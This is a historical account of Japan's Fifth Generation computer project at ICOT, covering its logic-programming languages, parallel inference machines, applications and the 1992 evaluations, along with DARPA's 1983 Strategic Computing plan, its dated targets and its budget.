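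There was a second gap, between the data flow machine's planned speed and the LIPS target. The committee expected the machine to execute 1 billion to 10 billion instructions per second. At 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference, this is 1 million to 100 million LIPS, so only the best case reaches the bottom of the target range. The plan therefore made sense only if new hardware could perform an inference in far fewer instructions than existing computers needed.

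Even a machine 10,000 times faster could look only eight steps further ahead if it had to try every path through a task like R1's. With about three ways forward at each step, each further step would triple the work. R1 had avoided such searches by using the knowledge in its rules, and LIPS does not measure the quality of the rules.

### ICOT's programme

ICOT began with about 40 researchers on loan from industry. It kept the upper speed target of 1 billion LIPS but narrowed its focus. ICOT's 1992 *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the aim as a new technology that used logic programming to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing. A prototype was due by the end of the project. The aim as described there includes no vocabulary sizes or accuracy rates, but the *Overview* is a retrospective, and ICOT had good reason by then to describe its aim in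 terms of what it had built.

Gaines, an outside observer, noticed the same narrowing much earlier. The original announcement had strongly emphasized AI and communication between people and computers, Gaines wrote in *Sixth Generation Computing* (1986), but ICOT was concentrating on machine architectures and doing no direct research on either. This description fits the early years better than the whole decade, since ICOT later worked on applications such as a legal reasoning system. But it is good evidence that ICOT had stopped using the committee's list as its work plan well before anyone could say whether the project had failed.

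The programme had three stages over ten years.

| Stage | Length | Planned result | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 3 years | Basic research and development | Inference on machines that take one step at a time |
| Intermediate | 4 years | The parts of the final system | The move to parallel inference |
| Final | 3 years | A working prototype | Parallel software and applications |

ICOT's first machine was mainly a tool for its own researchers. Gaines reported that this Sequential Inference Machine was due in December 1983, at 30,000 LIPS, and that a first parallel machine would follow in late 1984. Existing computers could easily reach 30,000 LIPS, so nearly all of the promised speed-up was still to come. To reach 1 billion LIPS, ICOT needed about fifteen doublings in a little over eight years. The number of gates on a chip was then doubling about every eighteen months, which would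 give five or six doublings in that time. The rest had to come from parallel processing and better designs.

According to ICOT, detailed planning for each stage was to wait until the end of the previous one, and the budget was to depend on results. This was sensible for basic research, because the planners could not know in 1982 which parallel designs would work. It also makes the project harder to judge, because in 1982 nobody had written a detailed plan for the second or third stage. The deadline had moved from 1990, when the committee wanted prototypes, to the spring of 1992, ten years after the April 1982 start.

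### Why logic

In logic programming, a programmer states facts and rules, and the machine works out the steps. Suppose the facts are that Hana is Ken's parent and Ken is Yui's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Yui's grandparent, the machine looks up Yui's parent, Ken, and then Ken's parent, Hana. This program takes three short lines in Prolog, the best-known logic language.

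The planners saw logic programming as a way to connect several of their goals. Facts in a logic program have the same form as rows in a relational database, so a knowledge base could grow out of existing database technology. The rules resemble those of an expert system. Logic programming also seemed to suit parallel hardware, because different processors can try different rules for answering a question at the same time and can sometimes check the separate conditions of one rule in parallel. If machines of every size ran the same logic language, a program could in principle move from a personal computer to a machine with thousands of processors.

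The committee had kept other options open. JIPDEC lists six candidate architectures, including an improved von Neumann machine and one for functional programming, the family that includes Lisp. It also calls for a problem-solving language that supports functional and object-oriented programming as well as logic programming. ICOT then based the whole project's core language on logic programming. This gave its hardware and software teams a common design, but a weakness in logic programming would affect nearly everything they built.

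Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, had chaired the committee's theory group. In a 1984 interview that Gaines quotes, Fuchi said people had studied the basic operation of thinking for more than 2,000 years and had arrived at logic, which was "not necessarily sufficient" but was the only solution available. He wanted more research on how people think. His argument is a fair reason to start with logic, but a weaker reason to expect the result to understand speech or translate documents within ten years.

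### Objections at the time

Gaines pointed out that a Prolog program depends on the order of its rules, even though the order makes no difference in pure logic. Suppose one rule says that a person's parents are ancestors, and another says that the parents of any ancestor are also ancestors. If the second rule comes first and starts by looking for an ancestor, Prolog applies that rule over and over and never reaches an answer. So the programmer still has to think about the steps that logic programming was supposed to handle. Researchers were developing versions of Prolog that explored several rules at once, and Gaines thought these would overcome the problem.

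Prolog also treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. If a patient's record does not mention a penicillin allergy, a Prolog program will treat her as not allergic. This works for an airline timetable, which lists every flight, but it is dangerous for a medical record, which may be incomplete.

Some of Gaines's objections were to standard logic. A person who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that it can fly, then drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In standard logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. People also cope with vague, missing and contradictory information, and Gaines thought the methods for adding these abilities to logic were still problematic. He suggested that "data and rule base" would be a more accurate name than "knowledge base".

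He still thought logic programming was a reasonable choice for the time, and expected researchers to build more powerful logics on top of it. His objections are more useful for judging the plan than Cooper and Kahn's general dismissal, because they identify specific things the software would have to do that Prolog did badly.

### Japanese promises and foreign additions

Some of the grand claims about the Fifth Generation came from its Japanese planners rather than foreign commentators. JIPDEC wrote that the new systems' intelligence would improve until it approached that of a human being. The passage Gaines quotes from the conference proceedings uses the word "match" instead. The committee also expected the computers to end the "software crisis", the rising cost and difficulty of writing programs. It even cited indications that they might help Japan produce all its own food.

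Such claims were official, and foreign readers could easily find them. The English summary that JIPDEC (1982) published for subscribers in Japan and abroad begins with several pages on social needs and benefits. But the committee attached no test to these hopes, and its measurable targets were much more modest. One was a computer that could answer questions with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which is far short of human intelligence. Critics are still right that the committee encouraged people to expect human-like machines, since it expected robots with senses and near-human intelligence in the 1990s.

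The prediction that Japan would take over the computer industry came mainly from Americans, above all from Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 book. The Japanese documents are more restrained, though they are openly nationalistic in places. The committee wanted Japan to stop following other countries and take the lead in computing, and it thought the project would give Japan bargaining power. It also argued that Japan, as an economic power, had a duty to the rest of the world to do the research.

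Foreign newspapers attributed another promise to the Fifth Generation project by confusing it with a second project. In January 1982 MITI had started the National Superspeed Computer Project, an eight-year effort to build a machine that could perform 10 billion arithmetic operations per second, about 60 times the peak speed of the Cray-1. Gaines complained that much of the press treated the two projects as one. The mistake was understandable, since the committee's 26 themes included a fast machine for arithmetic. But ICOT's machines were for logical inference, so their arithmetic speed is a poor measure of whether ICOT met its goals.

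## What the Fifth Generation project built

ICOT aimed to build a parallel machine but began with a single-processor workstation. Nobody had yet run a large research programme in Prolog, so the researchers needed a computer for writing and testing Prolog programs. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leading researchers, describes in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) how they progressed from this workstation to machines with hundreds of processors. Along the way, they had to switch to a programming language that lacked Prolog's automatic search.

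### The Prolog workstation

ICOT called the workstation the Personal Sequential Inference machine, or PSI. Its designers aimed to match the fastest Prolog system in the world, which ran on a DEC-20, a much larger computer. They based PSI's machine language, KL0, on Prolog and built the hardware to run it. The team wrote PSI's whole operating system in an extended version of Prolog. PSI reached about 35,000 LIPS, slightly more than its designers had planned, and ICOT produced about 100 machines for its researchers.

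The next model, PSI-II, ran at 330,000 LIPS in a cabinet one sixth of the size. This was ICOT's first tenfold gain in speed, and it came mostly from a better compiler and an improved design, without any parallel processing. The compiler drew on an instruction set that David Warren, who later evaluated the project, had published in 1983.

### How Prolog searches

Suppose a factory wants to buy a part for at most 100 yen from a supplier that has it in stock. A Prolog program for this needs four lines:

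```
price(tanaka, 90).
price(mori, 95).
in_stock(mori).
choose(S) :- price(S, P), P =< 100, in_stock(S).
```

The first three lines are facts. The fourth is a rule for choosing a supplier S, in which ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Prolog works through the conditions from left to right:

1. It finds the first price, which is Tanaka's, and sets S to Tanaka and P to 90.
2. The price is low enough, so Prolog moves on to the stock condition.
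3. It finds no fact about Tanaka's stock, so the condition fails. Prolog returns to its last choice, erases the values of S and P, and takes Mori's price instead.
4. Mori's price is also low enough and Mori has the part, so the answer is Mori.

Step 3 is backtracking. The programmer did not have to specify it, because Prolog automatically tries the alternatives until one works or none are left.

In principle, a second processor could check Mori while the first checks Tanaka. But each processor would need its own copy of S and P, and in a large program the machine would have to keep thousands of copies separate. Furukawa writes that this kind of search seemed too complicated to run efficiently in parallel. Prolog also had no good way to describe processes that run at once and wait for each other's results, which was necessary for writing a parallel machine's operating system.

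### How KL1 commits

Researchers outside Japan had already designed logic languages for parallel computing. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory published one in 1981, and Ehud Shapiro followed with Concurrent Prolog. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of KL1, the language of ICOT's parallel machines.

In KL1, a vertical bar divides a rule into a guard and a body. The guard is a test that decides whether the rule may run. The supplier's choice might look like this, with P1 as Tanaka's price and P2 as Mori's:

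```
choose(P1, P2, S) :- P1 =< 100 | S = tanaka.
choose(P1, P2, S) :- P2 =< 100 | S = mori.
```

Suppose two other processes, on separate processors, ask the suppliers for their prices. Each rule waits until the price in its guard arrives. If Tanaka answers first with 90, the first guard succeeds, and the machine sets S to Tanaka and discards the second rule. Researchers call this committed choice. If Tanaka then turns out to have no stock, the program cannot go back and try Mori, whereas a Prolog program would.

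Committed choice made parallel processing much simpler. The machine never has to undo a value or keep a separate copy for each alternative. Processes coordinate by waiting for their data, so a programmer can write many small processes without saying exactly when each should run.

But the loss of automatic search was serious, as Furukawa acknowledges, because searching among alternatives is a large part of symbolic AI. KL1 programmers had to write the search themselves. In the example, they could list every supplier that charges at most 100 yen and then check each one's stock. ICOT's researchers found several general techniques, but each had limits. One worked well for algorithms but required the programmer to know in advance which values would be inputs and which would be outputs, so it was impractical for databases, which people can query in too many different ways.

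Programmers also had to help decide where each process ran. Basic operations were 10 to 100 times slower when they crossed the network between processors, so a program that distributed its work poorly could lose most of the benefit of a parallel machine. KL1 let programmers add notes that assigned each process a processor and a priority. ICOT automated the distribution of work for one class of search problems, but Furukawa says there was no universal method.

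All this weakened the original case for logic programming, which was that a programmer could state facts and rules and leave the steps to the machine. The survey *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) takes the word "kernel" in KL1's full name, Kernel Language 1, as a sign that ICOT hoped to restore Prolog's search later. But KL1 kept its basic character until the project ended.

In *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), Carl Hewitt argues that ICOT underestimated direct message passing, in which independent program objects send each other requests. He is hardly neutral, since he helped invent the leading model of message passing. But ICOT's own circuit-design program, written in KL1, partly supports him because it consisted of objects that exchanged messages.

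### The parallel inference machines

ICOT's first parallel computer, Multi-PSI, used the processors of the PSI workstation, so only the network controller had to be new. Programmers could work on Multi-PSI while other teams designed the final hardware, the parallel inference machines (PIMs). ICOT chose to build five PIM models with different designs so that it could compare them.

| Model | Processors | How the processors were connected | Main use |
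|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | Groups of eight with shared memory, on a network | Large software experiments |
| PIM/c | 256 | Groups of eight with shared memory, on a network | Large software experiments |
| PIM/m | 256 | A two-dimensional grid | Large software experiments |
| PIM/i | 16 | Shared memory | Tests of hardware design |
| PIM/k | 16 | Shared memory with two levels of cache | Tests of hardware design |

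The plan called for a prototype with a thousand processors, but the largest single machine had 512. ICOT's brochure *Achievements of the FGCS Project* claims about 1,000 "in total", and the five machines in the table had 1,056 between them.

Feigenbaum, whose 1983 book had raised the alarm about the project in America, surveyed its results with Howard Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). They report a speed of 150 million LIPS, near the bottom of the planned range of 100 million to 1 billion. Starting from PSI's 35,000 LIPS, ICOT had achieved about twelve of the fifteen doublings needed to reach 1 billion.

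If the 150 million LIPS figure is for the 512-processor PIM/p, each processor ran at just under 300,000 LIPS, slightly slower than a PSI-II. Nearly all the gain after PSI-II would have come from adding processors.

ICOT's demonstration sheet *What is PIM?* gives a higher figure for PIM/p, an estimate of about 250 million steps per second for the full machine, based on 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second for one processor. The test program, "append", joins two lists by repeating one simple rule, so it is a good test of peak speed but doesn't show how fast other programs would run. Furukawa warned that practical programs might run much more slowly than the peak.

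LIPS may also not have measured the same thing throughout the project. In a KL1 step, the machine doesn't have to prepare to backtrack, but it does have to check whether data have arrived. So 150 million LIPS in KL1 is not strictly equivalent to 150 million LIPS in Prolog, the language the project began with.

The hardware arrived late. In early March 1992, a few weeks before the ten-year plan ended, a PIM/m with 256 processors had only just begun to run a couple of test programs, which left application developers very little time on a full-size machine.

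The operating system, PIMOS, was a considerable achievement. It divided memory and processors among several users and included tools that showed how evenly a program was spreading its work. ICOT wrote it entirely in KL1. The June 1992 *Evaluation Report* by the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel puts its length at about 133,000 lines. Bibel thought PIMOS disproved the common belief that logic was unsuitable for software that has to keep track of a changing state. ICOT also claimed that PIMOS could in principle manage a million processors, but it had no machine with close to that many on which to test this.

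### Theorem proving

ICOT's research manager, Shunichi Uchida, recalls that it had about 20 parallel applications by the last stage of the project (Uchida 1994, in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*). The most convincing was MGTP, a program for proving mathematical theorems.

To prove a theorem, MGTP assumes the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. It starts from known facts and applies rules to them. When a rule yields "A or B", MGTP splits the problem into one case where A is true and another where B is true. If every case ends in a contradiction, it has proved the theorem. The cases are independent, so different processors can work on them with little communication.

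On some hard problems, MGTP ran about 200 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. It also solved previously open problems. According to Stickel's *Report on ICOT* (1992), one of these took three hours on 256 processors and would have taken a month on a single processor of the same power. This implies a speed-up of about 240, close to the maximum of 256.

At DARPA in 1983, Kahn had described the difficulty of having a machine divide up a symbolic program while the program is running. Nobody can predict how MGTP's cases will branch, yet ICOT kept hundreds of processors busy with them. This is good evidence that parallel machines can speed up at least some irregular symbolic work.

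MGTP was a favourable case, however. The fast version handled only problems in which every new fact is free of variables, such as "Hana is Ken's parent", so KL1's own matching of rules to facts was enough. For more general problems, ICOT had to write the matching as a KL1 program, which Furukawa says makes it 10 to 100 times slower. The *Report on ICOT* adds that the general version reached high speed-ups only after much experimenting with how to distribute the work, and it describes the fast version as a niche prover.

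Mathematical programs also avoid the main difficulty of building expert systems, which is gathering expert knowledge. A mathematician can write down the axioms of an algebraic theory in a few lines, whereas R1's developers spent months collecting and correcting rules.

### Circuits, proteins and law

Other applications gained less or were harder to judge. One program routed the connections between parts of a chip around obstacles. Each segment of wire was an object that queried its neighbours to find how close they could get to the destination. The program ran 16 times as fast with 64 processors as with one, so three quarters of the machine's capacity went to waste. The run took about as long as on one high-end general-purpose computer. Furukawa expected PIM/p to run the program 20 times faster.

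The comparison with an ordinary computer is especially useful because most of ICOT's speed-ups compare a parallel machine with one of its own processors. Bibel was right that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors in several cases, and he considered this an important experimental result. But a machine can scale this way and still be no faster than other computers on the market.

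The protein program lined up related proteins so that biologists could see which parts correspond. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. To align ADHE with AHIE, the program can put a gap in each:

```
ADH-E
A-HIE
```

Every gap or mismatched pair carries a penalty, and the program searches for the arrangement with the lowest total. For two proteins, it fills in a grid, calculating the best alignment up to each point from the neighbouring points. Each additional protein adds a dimension to the grid. With 100 letters per protein, two proteins need about 10,000 points, three need a million and four need 100 million. ICOT therefore aligned proteins three at a time, merged the results and improved them with simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

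Furukawa found the improvement surprisingly good, but he gives no speed-up factor and no comparison with the programs biologists already used. The demonstration shows that people could write a useful scientific program in KL1. It is weaker evidence about reasoning with knowledge, because filling in a regular grid of costs is closer to numerical computing.

HELIC-II, the legal program, came closer to the original idea of a computer that reasons over a store of knowledge. A user described a criminal case, and the program listed the judgments a court might reach. It had one knowledge base of legal rules, including the penal code, and another of past cases, each with its own inference engine. The engine for the legal rules used MGTP.

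Uchida considered HELIC-II the best overall test of ICOT's technology because it combined so many of the project's results. He reports that parallel processing made the system faster but does not say by how much, and he does not compare its predictions with real verdicts. He also writes that the research was still very far from its ultimate goal, and that further progress would require much more help from legal experts. Builders of expert systems in the United States had also found that they needed people to supply the knowledge.

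Very little of this addressed the committee's 1981 targets for translation and conversation. Furukawa mentions DUALS, a language-understanding program that ran on ICOT's earlier software, but gives no vocabulary size or error rate.

### The evaluations of 1992

ICOT invited foreign researchers to a conference in Tokyo in June 1992 and asked some of them to evaluate the project. Most of these evaluators praised it. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, wrote that ICOT had met its main concrete target, a speed of more than 100 million LIPS, and called this an outstanding accomplishment. Shapiro (1992) agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals. The speakers at the evaluation workshop especially praised the language and PIMOS.

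These judges were well informed, but they had a stake in the project. Warren's instruction set had helped to speed up PSI-II, and Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog had influenced KL1. Shapiro joked that the workshop resembled "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, because one logic-programming researcher after another stood up to praise the project and ask for ICOT to continue. He also proposed that ICOT fund outside research groups, with, for example, 50 grants of ¥10 million a year.

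*The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective, had a similar slant. It collected personal accounts, at least four of them by people who had worked on the project. Another contributor, Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming, recalled his delight that Japan had chosen his field.

These evaluators were friendly to the project, which makes their criticisms particularly credible. Warren thought ICOT had spent too much effort on hardware and operating systems and too little on knowledge processing and applications, which had been central to the original idea. He also warned that commercial machines tend to overtake special hardware. Bibel was more hopeful about special hardware for logic, but he could only speculate, because nobody had run the experiment that would settle the question.

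Shapiro's main complaint was that the applications showed ICOT's approach was practical but did not show that it was clearly better than the alternatives. He blamed the short time available and, above all, the artificial setting, since he believed that the people who need an application should develop it. R1 supports his point, since Digital's staff depended on it and kept reporting its mistakes.

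The Swedish evaluators Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, traced part of the problem to the project's organisation. ICOT had a fixed ten-year term, and most of its staff were on temporary loan from computer companies. They argued that ICOT could not maximise both its scientific and its industrial results under these conditions. This is a reasonable defence of the researchers, but a weaker one of MITI, which had set the conditions.

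Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that ICOT's applications never got beyond demonstrations. They also found that computer manufacturers had become disenchanted because the project lacked useful applications and used a programming language outside the mainstream. A high-level committee that MITI appointed to assess the results rated them highly as academic work but judged them too far from the market for companies to turn them into products within a few years.

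Supporters and critics mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about which promises the project should be judged by. In his *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, the Swedish researcher Tärnlund explicitly judged ICOT by its practical research plan and not by the larger vision that had inspired people. By that standard, the project was largely a success. But the plan was only part of what Japan had announced in 1981, and Warren conceded that the announcement had raised expectations the project could never have satisfied.

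### Free software and closure

MITI had already extended the final stage by a year, to March 1993, to allow time for evaluation and improvements. At the June 1992 conference, it announced a two-year follow-on project to spread ICOT's technology more widely.

The follow-on project was much smaller. In the 1991 financial year, the Fifth Generation project had a budget of ¥7.2 billion, with 90 people at ICOT and about 500 at companies under contract. Ishikawa gives a figure of around 100 engineers, which evidently leaves out most of the company staff. By 1993 the budget was ¥1.3 billion, and the staff had fallen to 40 at ICOT and 50 from the companies. About 30 researchers had moved to universities, and many of them earned doctorates for their work on the project.

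ICOT began giving away its software in August 1992, but few people could use the larger programs, which ran only on PSI or PIM machines. The follow-on team therefore wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 into C, a language that almost any computer could run. KLIC's first version appeared in November 1993 and reached 3.7 million LIPS on a DEC workstation, at least six times the speed of one PIM processor.

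By December 1994, more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files of ICOT's software, and dozens of universities were using KLIC to teach parallel programming. Uchida wrote that computer companies had recently become more supportive, but he named no product based on the software. ICOT closed in March 1995, with plans to maintain and distribute the free software for a few more years.

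## DARPA's 1983 plan and its dated targets

ICOT concentrated on building a machine and left most applications until late in the project. DARPA's planners worked in the opposite direction. They chose three military systems that nobody could yet build, estimated what abilities these would need, and then estimated what computers and chips could supply those abilities. DARPA's plan of October 1983 sets out the logic in three steps:

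1. Applications determine the requirements for intelligent functions, such as vision and speech.
2. Intelligent functions determine the requirements for the design of computers.
3. The computers determine the requirements for chips and shared services, such as networks.

The planners used the word "pull" for the effect of a demanding application on research. They drew the programme as a pyramid, with shared services at the bottom, then chips, computers and intelligent functions, and the military systems near the top. The chips, computers and intelligent functions made up the "technology base", DARPA's term for general research that many applications could use.

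### Three military systems

DARPA argued that ordinary programs could not cope with surprises in war. Its example was a radar used in a recent conflict against an enemy who had the same model. The enemy sent aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon, and the radar followed the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but programmers had to write and test it at home and then fly the new software out to the radar sites, which took several days. DARPA expected people could change an expert system's knowledge base much more quickly, though XCON's upkeep suggests this was optimistic.

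The planners chose one application for each armed service. For the Army, they imagined an autonomous land vehicle that could travel up to 50 km cross-country on a reconnaissance mission, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. It would plan a route from a digital map, correct its position by recognising landmarks, avoid obstacles, identify targets and report its findings. For the Air Force, they proposed a pilot's associate, which would monitor the aircraft, take over routine tasks and respond to speech. The Navy would get a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It would suggest what the enemy might do next, simulate possible responses and draft the orders for the one the commander chose.

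DARPA was open to changing these three applications. Kahn's May 1983 draft had an underwater vehicle instead of a land vehicle, and the October plan left open a return to it. An application had to be useful to the armed forces and demand an "aggressive but feasible" level of ability from the research. The advisory panel that reviewed the programme's military uses called the three choices "absolutely right" as problems to drive research. But its report, the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), also records that members disagreed substantially over whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat. The land vehicle is therefore better understood as a test problem for computer vision than as a weapon whose value the planners had established.

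### Kahn's research and Cooper's applications

Kahn's first proposal, a September 1982 draft, was much looser. It sorted sixteen AI topics into three groups, and he wanted to start with the group closest to being ready. He expected only one or two specific military uses to get very far within six years. As Roland and Shiman describe it, he wanted to build the technology base and trusted that applications would follow.

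Cooper thought he could not sell this to Congress. He wanted to know how anyone would measure success, and what the country would get for $700 million that it would not get for $600 million. He had run a NASA centre before coming to DARPA, and Kahn and his colleagues suspected him of copying the Apollo moon programme, in which managers chose a goal, worked back through the steps and put a date on each one. Kahn thought this method suited engineering projects that applied known techniques to a new problem, but not research.

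Kahn's objection was much stronger for AI than for hardware. His May 1983 draft therefore gave dates for the machines, such as a system with 1,000 processors in 1987, but only performance measures, without dates, for AI. One program would identify military hardware a mile away with 90 per cent accuracy, and another would understand a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words in a very noisy place.

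Kahn sought dates for the final plan from computer researchers around the country, most of them from the community DARPA already supported. He asked them for ambitious but realistic estimates of where their fields might be in five or ten years with appropriate funding. DARPA put their answers on timelines and coordinated them with one another.

These researchers knew more about the subject than anyone else, but there are two reasons to expect their dates to be early. Many of them stood to receive some of the money. They were also asked what might be possible, and the date when something might be possible is usually earlier than the date when it will probably happen.

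Coordinating the dates made this worse, because a vehicle would need the vision program, the computer and the chips all at once. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being ready on time, independent of the others, the chance of all three being ready on time would be only about one in three.

The final plan included the dates Cooper wanted but dropped some of Kahn's measures, an odd result for a process meant to make the research easier to measure. The dated objectives for vision have no accuracy figure like the 90 per cent in the May draft. DARPA also cut the target vocabulary for very noisy places from 500 words to 200 when it added a date.

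The compromise also left a practical problem. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper wanted to use the applications to steer research funding as well as to explain the programme to politicians. But Roland and Shiman ask how engineers could start designing an application before the technology it depended on existed. Using available parts would not advance research, and waiting for new ones would put the engineers behind schedule. The plan detailed what each group should produce but included little on how the groups would work together.

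### Targets by fiscal year

DARPA called each dated capability a functional objective. The dates are US fiscal years, so fiscal year 1986 ran from October 1985 through September 1986.

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Model and recognise simple terrain with crude objects | 100 words from a known speaker, in severe noise and under moderate stress | Some understanding of commands, data and questions |
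| 1988 | Recognise landmarks in simple terrain and match them to maps | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, with low noise and stress | Understand text in one field, such as a paragraph of intelligence about an air threat |
| 1989 | – | 200 words of connected speech from any speaker, in severe noise and under high stress | – |
| 1990 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | – | Help a user plan by holding a conversation about the task |
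| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, from any speaker, in moderate noise and under low stress | – |
| 1993 | – | – | Support several users' planning and understand streams of text |

The speech column combines two lines of research. The 1986 and 1989 targets were for the cockpit, where a small vocabulary could be useful but noise might reach 115 decibels and the pilot would speak through a mask during violent manoeuvres. The 1988 and 1992 targets were for battle management, which needed a large vocabulary in a quieter setting. Between 1988 and 1992, researchers were to increase the battle-management vocabulary tenfold, move to natural grammar and make the system work for speakers it had not been trained on.

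The earliest targets were fairly safe. For language, the first system would combine existing techniques and extend them slightly. Later targets required new kinds of ability, so even a team that met its 1986 target could not be confident of meeting the one for 1992. A program can recognise a hill on a map from a single picture, but reconnaissance in a changing environment requires it to detect movement and work out how that movement relates to everything else in the scene.

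Many of the objectives also lack a pass mark. The speech targets specify vocabulary, noise and grammar but not an acceptable error rate, which is also missing from the Japanese committee's speech targets. "Complex terrain" could mean a field with a few bushes or a forest. DARPA did require one part of the language system to classify text, store the key events and retrieve information with at least 95 per cent accuracy, but someone would still have to decide which events in a report were key.

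### From a corridor to open country

The planners based their estimates of computing power largely on laboratory systems. For vision, they cited a university robot that found its way down a corridor around obstacles, stopping after each metre to analyse the scene for 15 minutes. A person walks at about 1.4 metres per second, so at walking pace the robot would have about 0.7 seconds per metre instead of 900. It would need a computer about 1,300 times as fast, which DARPA rounded to three orders of magnitude.

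The land vehicle was supposed to go much faster. At 60 km/h it would cover a metre in 0.06 seconds, so it would need a computer 15,000 times as fast as the robot's if it analysed the scene at every metre, as the robot did. It could analyse the scene less often if it could see reliably far enough ahead.

DARPA made two estimates of the computing speed the vehicle's vision would need. It estimated 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second when describing the vehicle, and 1 trillion operations per second, at least ten times as many, in the section on vision research. The first estimate may have come from calculations like the one above. DARPA did not specify the robot's computer, but if that computer ran at 1 million instructions per second, like the slower Lisp machines of the time, one 15,000 times as fast would run at 15 billion. The second estimate was for the project's "long-range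 objectives", so it may allow for more complicated scenes and for work the vehicle would do on the way.

The improvement DARPA said it needed is also uncertain. The Defense Department's scanned copy has "factor of 106", presumably 10<sup>6</sup> with the superscript lost. But the planners had just written that affordable computers ran at less than 100 million operations per second, and going from 100 million to 1 trillion is an improvement of only 10<sup>4</sup>. A factor of a million would make sense if they started from a computer that performed 1 million operations per second.

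DARPA made similar estimates for other tasks.

| Task | Estimated speed, in instructions or operations per second |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition in the cockpit, first demonstration | 40 million |
| Natural language for battle management | 1 billion |
| Expert systems for battle management | 10 billion |
| Speech recognition with 10,000 words, any speaker | 20 billion |
| Vision for the land vehicle | 10 billion to 100 billion, or 1 trillion |
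| *Fastest single-processor computers in 1983* | *30 million to 40 million* |

The planners expected single processors to improve slowly, so most of the gain had to come from parallel machines. They thought conventional methods could eventually make Lisp machines about 50 times as fast, reaching roughly 50 million instructions per second. They also wanted general-purpose machines with 1,000 processors. If each processor reached that speed and none had to wait, the machine would run at 50 billion instructions per second. That is within the first estimate for vision but only a twentieth of the second estimate.

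Another of DARPA's planned machines, a signal processor, did have a target of 1 trillion operations per second by the end of the decade. It would pass data through rows of simple processors that repeat the same arithmetic. This design would suit the early stages of vision, such as finding edges, because a computer can work on every part of an image at once. Deciding that the edges belong to a road is a symbolic problem, and Kahn had already explained why such problems are harder to divide.

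The computer also had to fit inside the vehicle. DARPA allowed 6 to 15 cubic feet, 200 to 500 pounds and less than a kilowatt of power, including cooling. The planners estimated that existing computers exceeded these limits by a factor of 10 to 10,000.

The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that a faster computer would make the robot's method good enough. A corridor has flat floors and straight walls, but a vehicle outdoors must handle shadows, changing light and partly hidden objects. The planners knew that existing programs recognised objects only in very specific settings, and they made more general methods an early research priority. They could calculate the speed required to run an existing method in 0.06 seconds, but not when someone would invent a more general one. The estimate is best understood as the computing power the vehicle would need if researchers first solved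 outdoor vision.

### More rules at higher speeds

DARPA estimated the size of its expert systems in the same way, by scaling up from laboratory experiments.

| System | Rules | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical existing system | 2,000 | 50 to 100 rule firings per second |
| Navigation for the land vehicle | 6,500 | 7,000 rule firings per second |
| Monitoring an aircraft's basic systems | Several thousand | Perhaps 100 times existing speeds |
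| Battle management | 20,000 | 10 billion instructions per second |
| General goal for the technology | 30,000 | 12,000 rule firings per second, at up to five times real time |

"Five times real time" means that the system would simulate 100 seconds of fighting in 20 seconds. A commander comparing several plans cannot wait for each one to play out at the speed of a battle.

For navigation, the number of rules had to roughly triple and the speed had to rise 70 to 140 times. DARPA noted that firing a single rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. At 10,000 instructions each, 7,000 firings per second would take 70 million instructions per second, about twice the speed of the fastest single-processor computers in 1983. This was much less demanding than the requirement for vision. The estimate could easily be too low, because the planners expected each firing to need more instructions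 as situations became more complex. They warned that their figures for rules per second were "for comparison purposes only".

The number of rules was the more doubtful part. John McDermott, who wrote R1, had guessed too low a number even for a few months' work on a task he already understood. DARPA was estimating the rules needed to drive across unfamiliar country, which no expert system had done.

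The Defense Science Board compared a laboratory demonstration, which might have 100 rules and take a day to respond, with a system on which lives depended, which might need 10,000 rules and have to respond in a second. Much of the plan concerned faster machines, but the panel, which supported the programme, warned that collecting this many rules could cost more than everything else combined, including the hardware.

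DARPA's planners identified collecting and formulating knowledge as the slowest part of building an expert system, and they hoped to automate it by having computers acquire rules directly from experts, text and data. The panel recommended the same approach. But a program would have to understand text to learn rules from it, and DARPA listed the difficulty of giving programs enough knowledge as a main obstacle to language understanding. Each line of research therefore depended partly on the other. The two could still have advanced together in small steps, but their dependence on each other made a fixed date for 30,000 rules much less reliable.

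### The budget

DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three fiscal years.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Shared equipment and services | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **50** | **95** | **150** |

Only about 16 per cent of this money was for the applications that dominated the case to Congress, while more than half was for the technology base. In his May draft, Kahn had set aside about 19 per cent of the first phase's money for applications, so Cooper's insistence on military products changed the argument for the programme more than it changed the early spending. DARPA expected applications to take a growing share in the late 1980s, after spending on the technology base peaked in 1987 or 1988.

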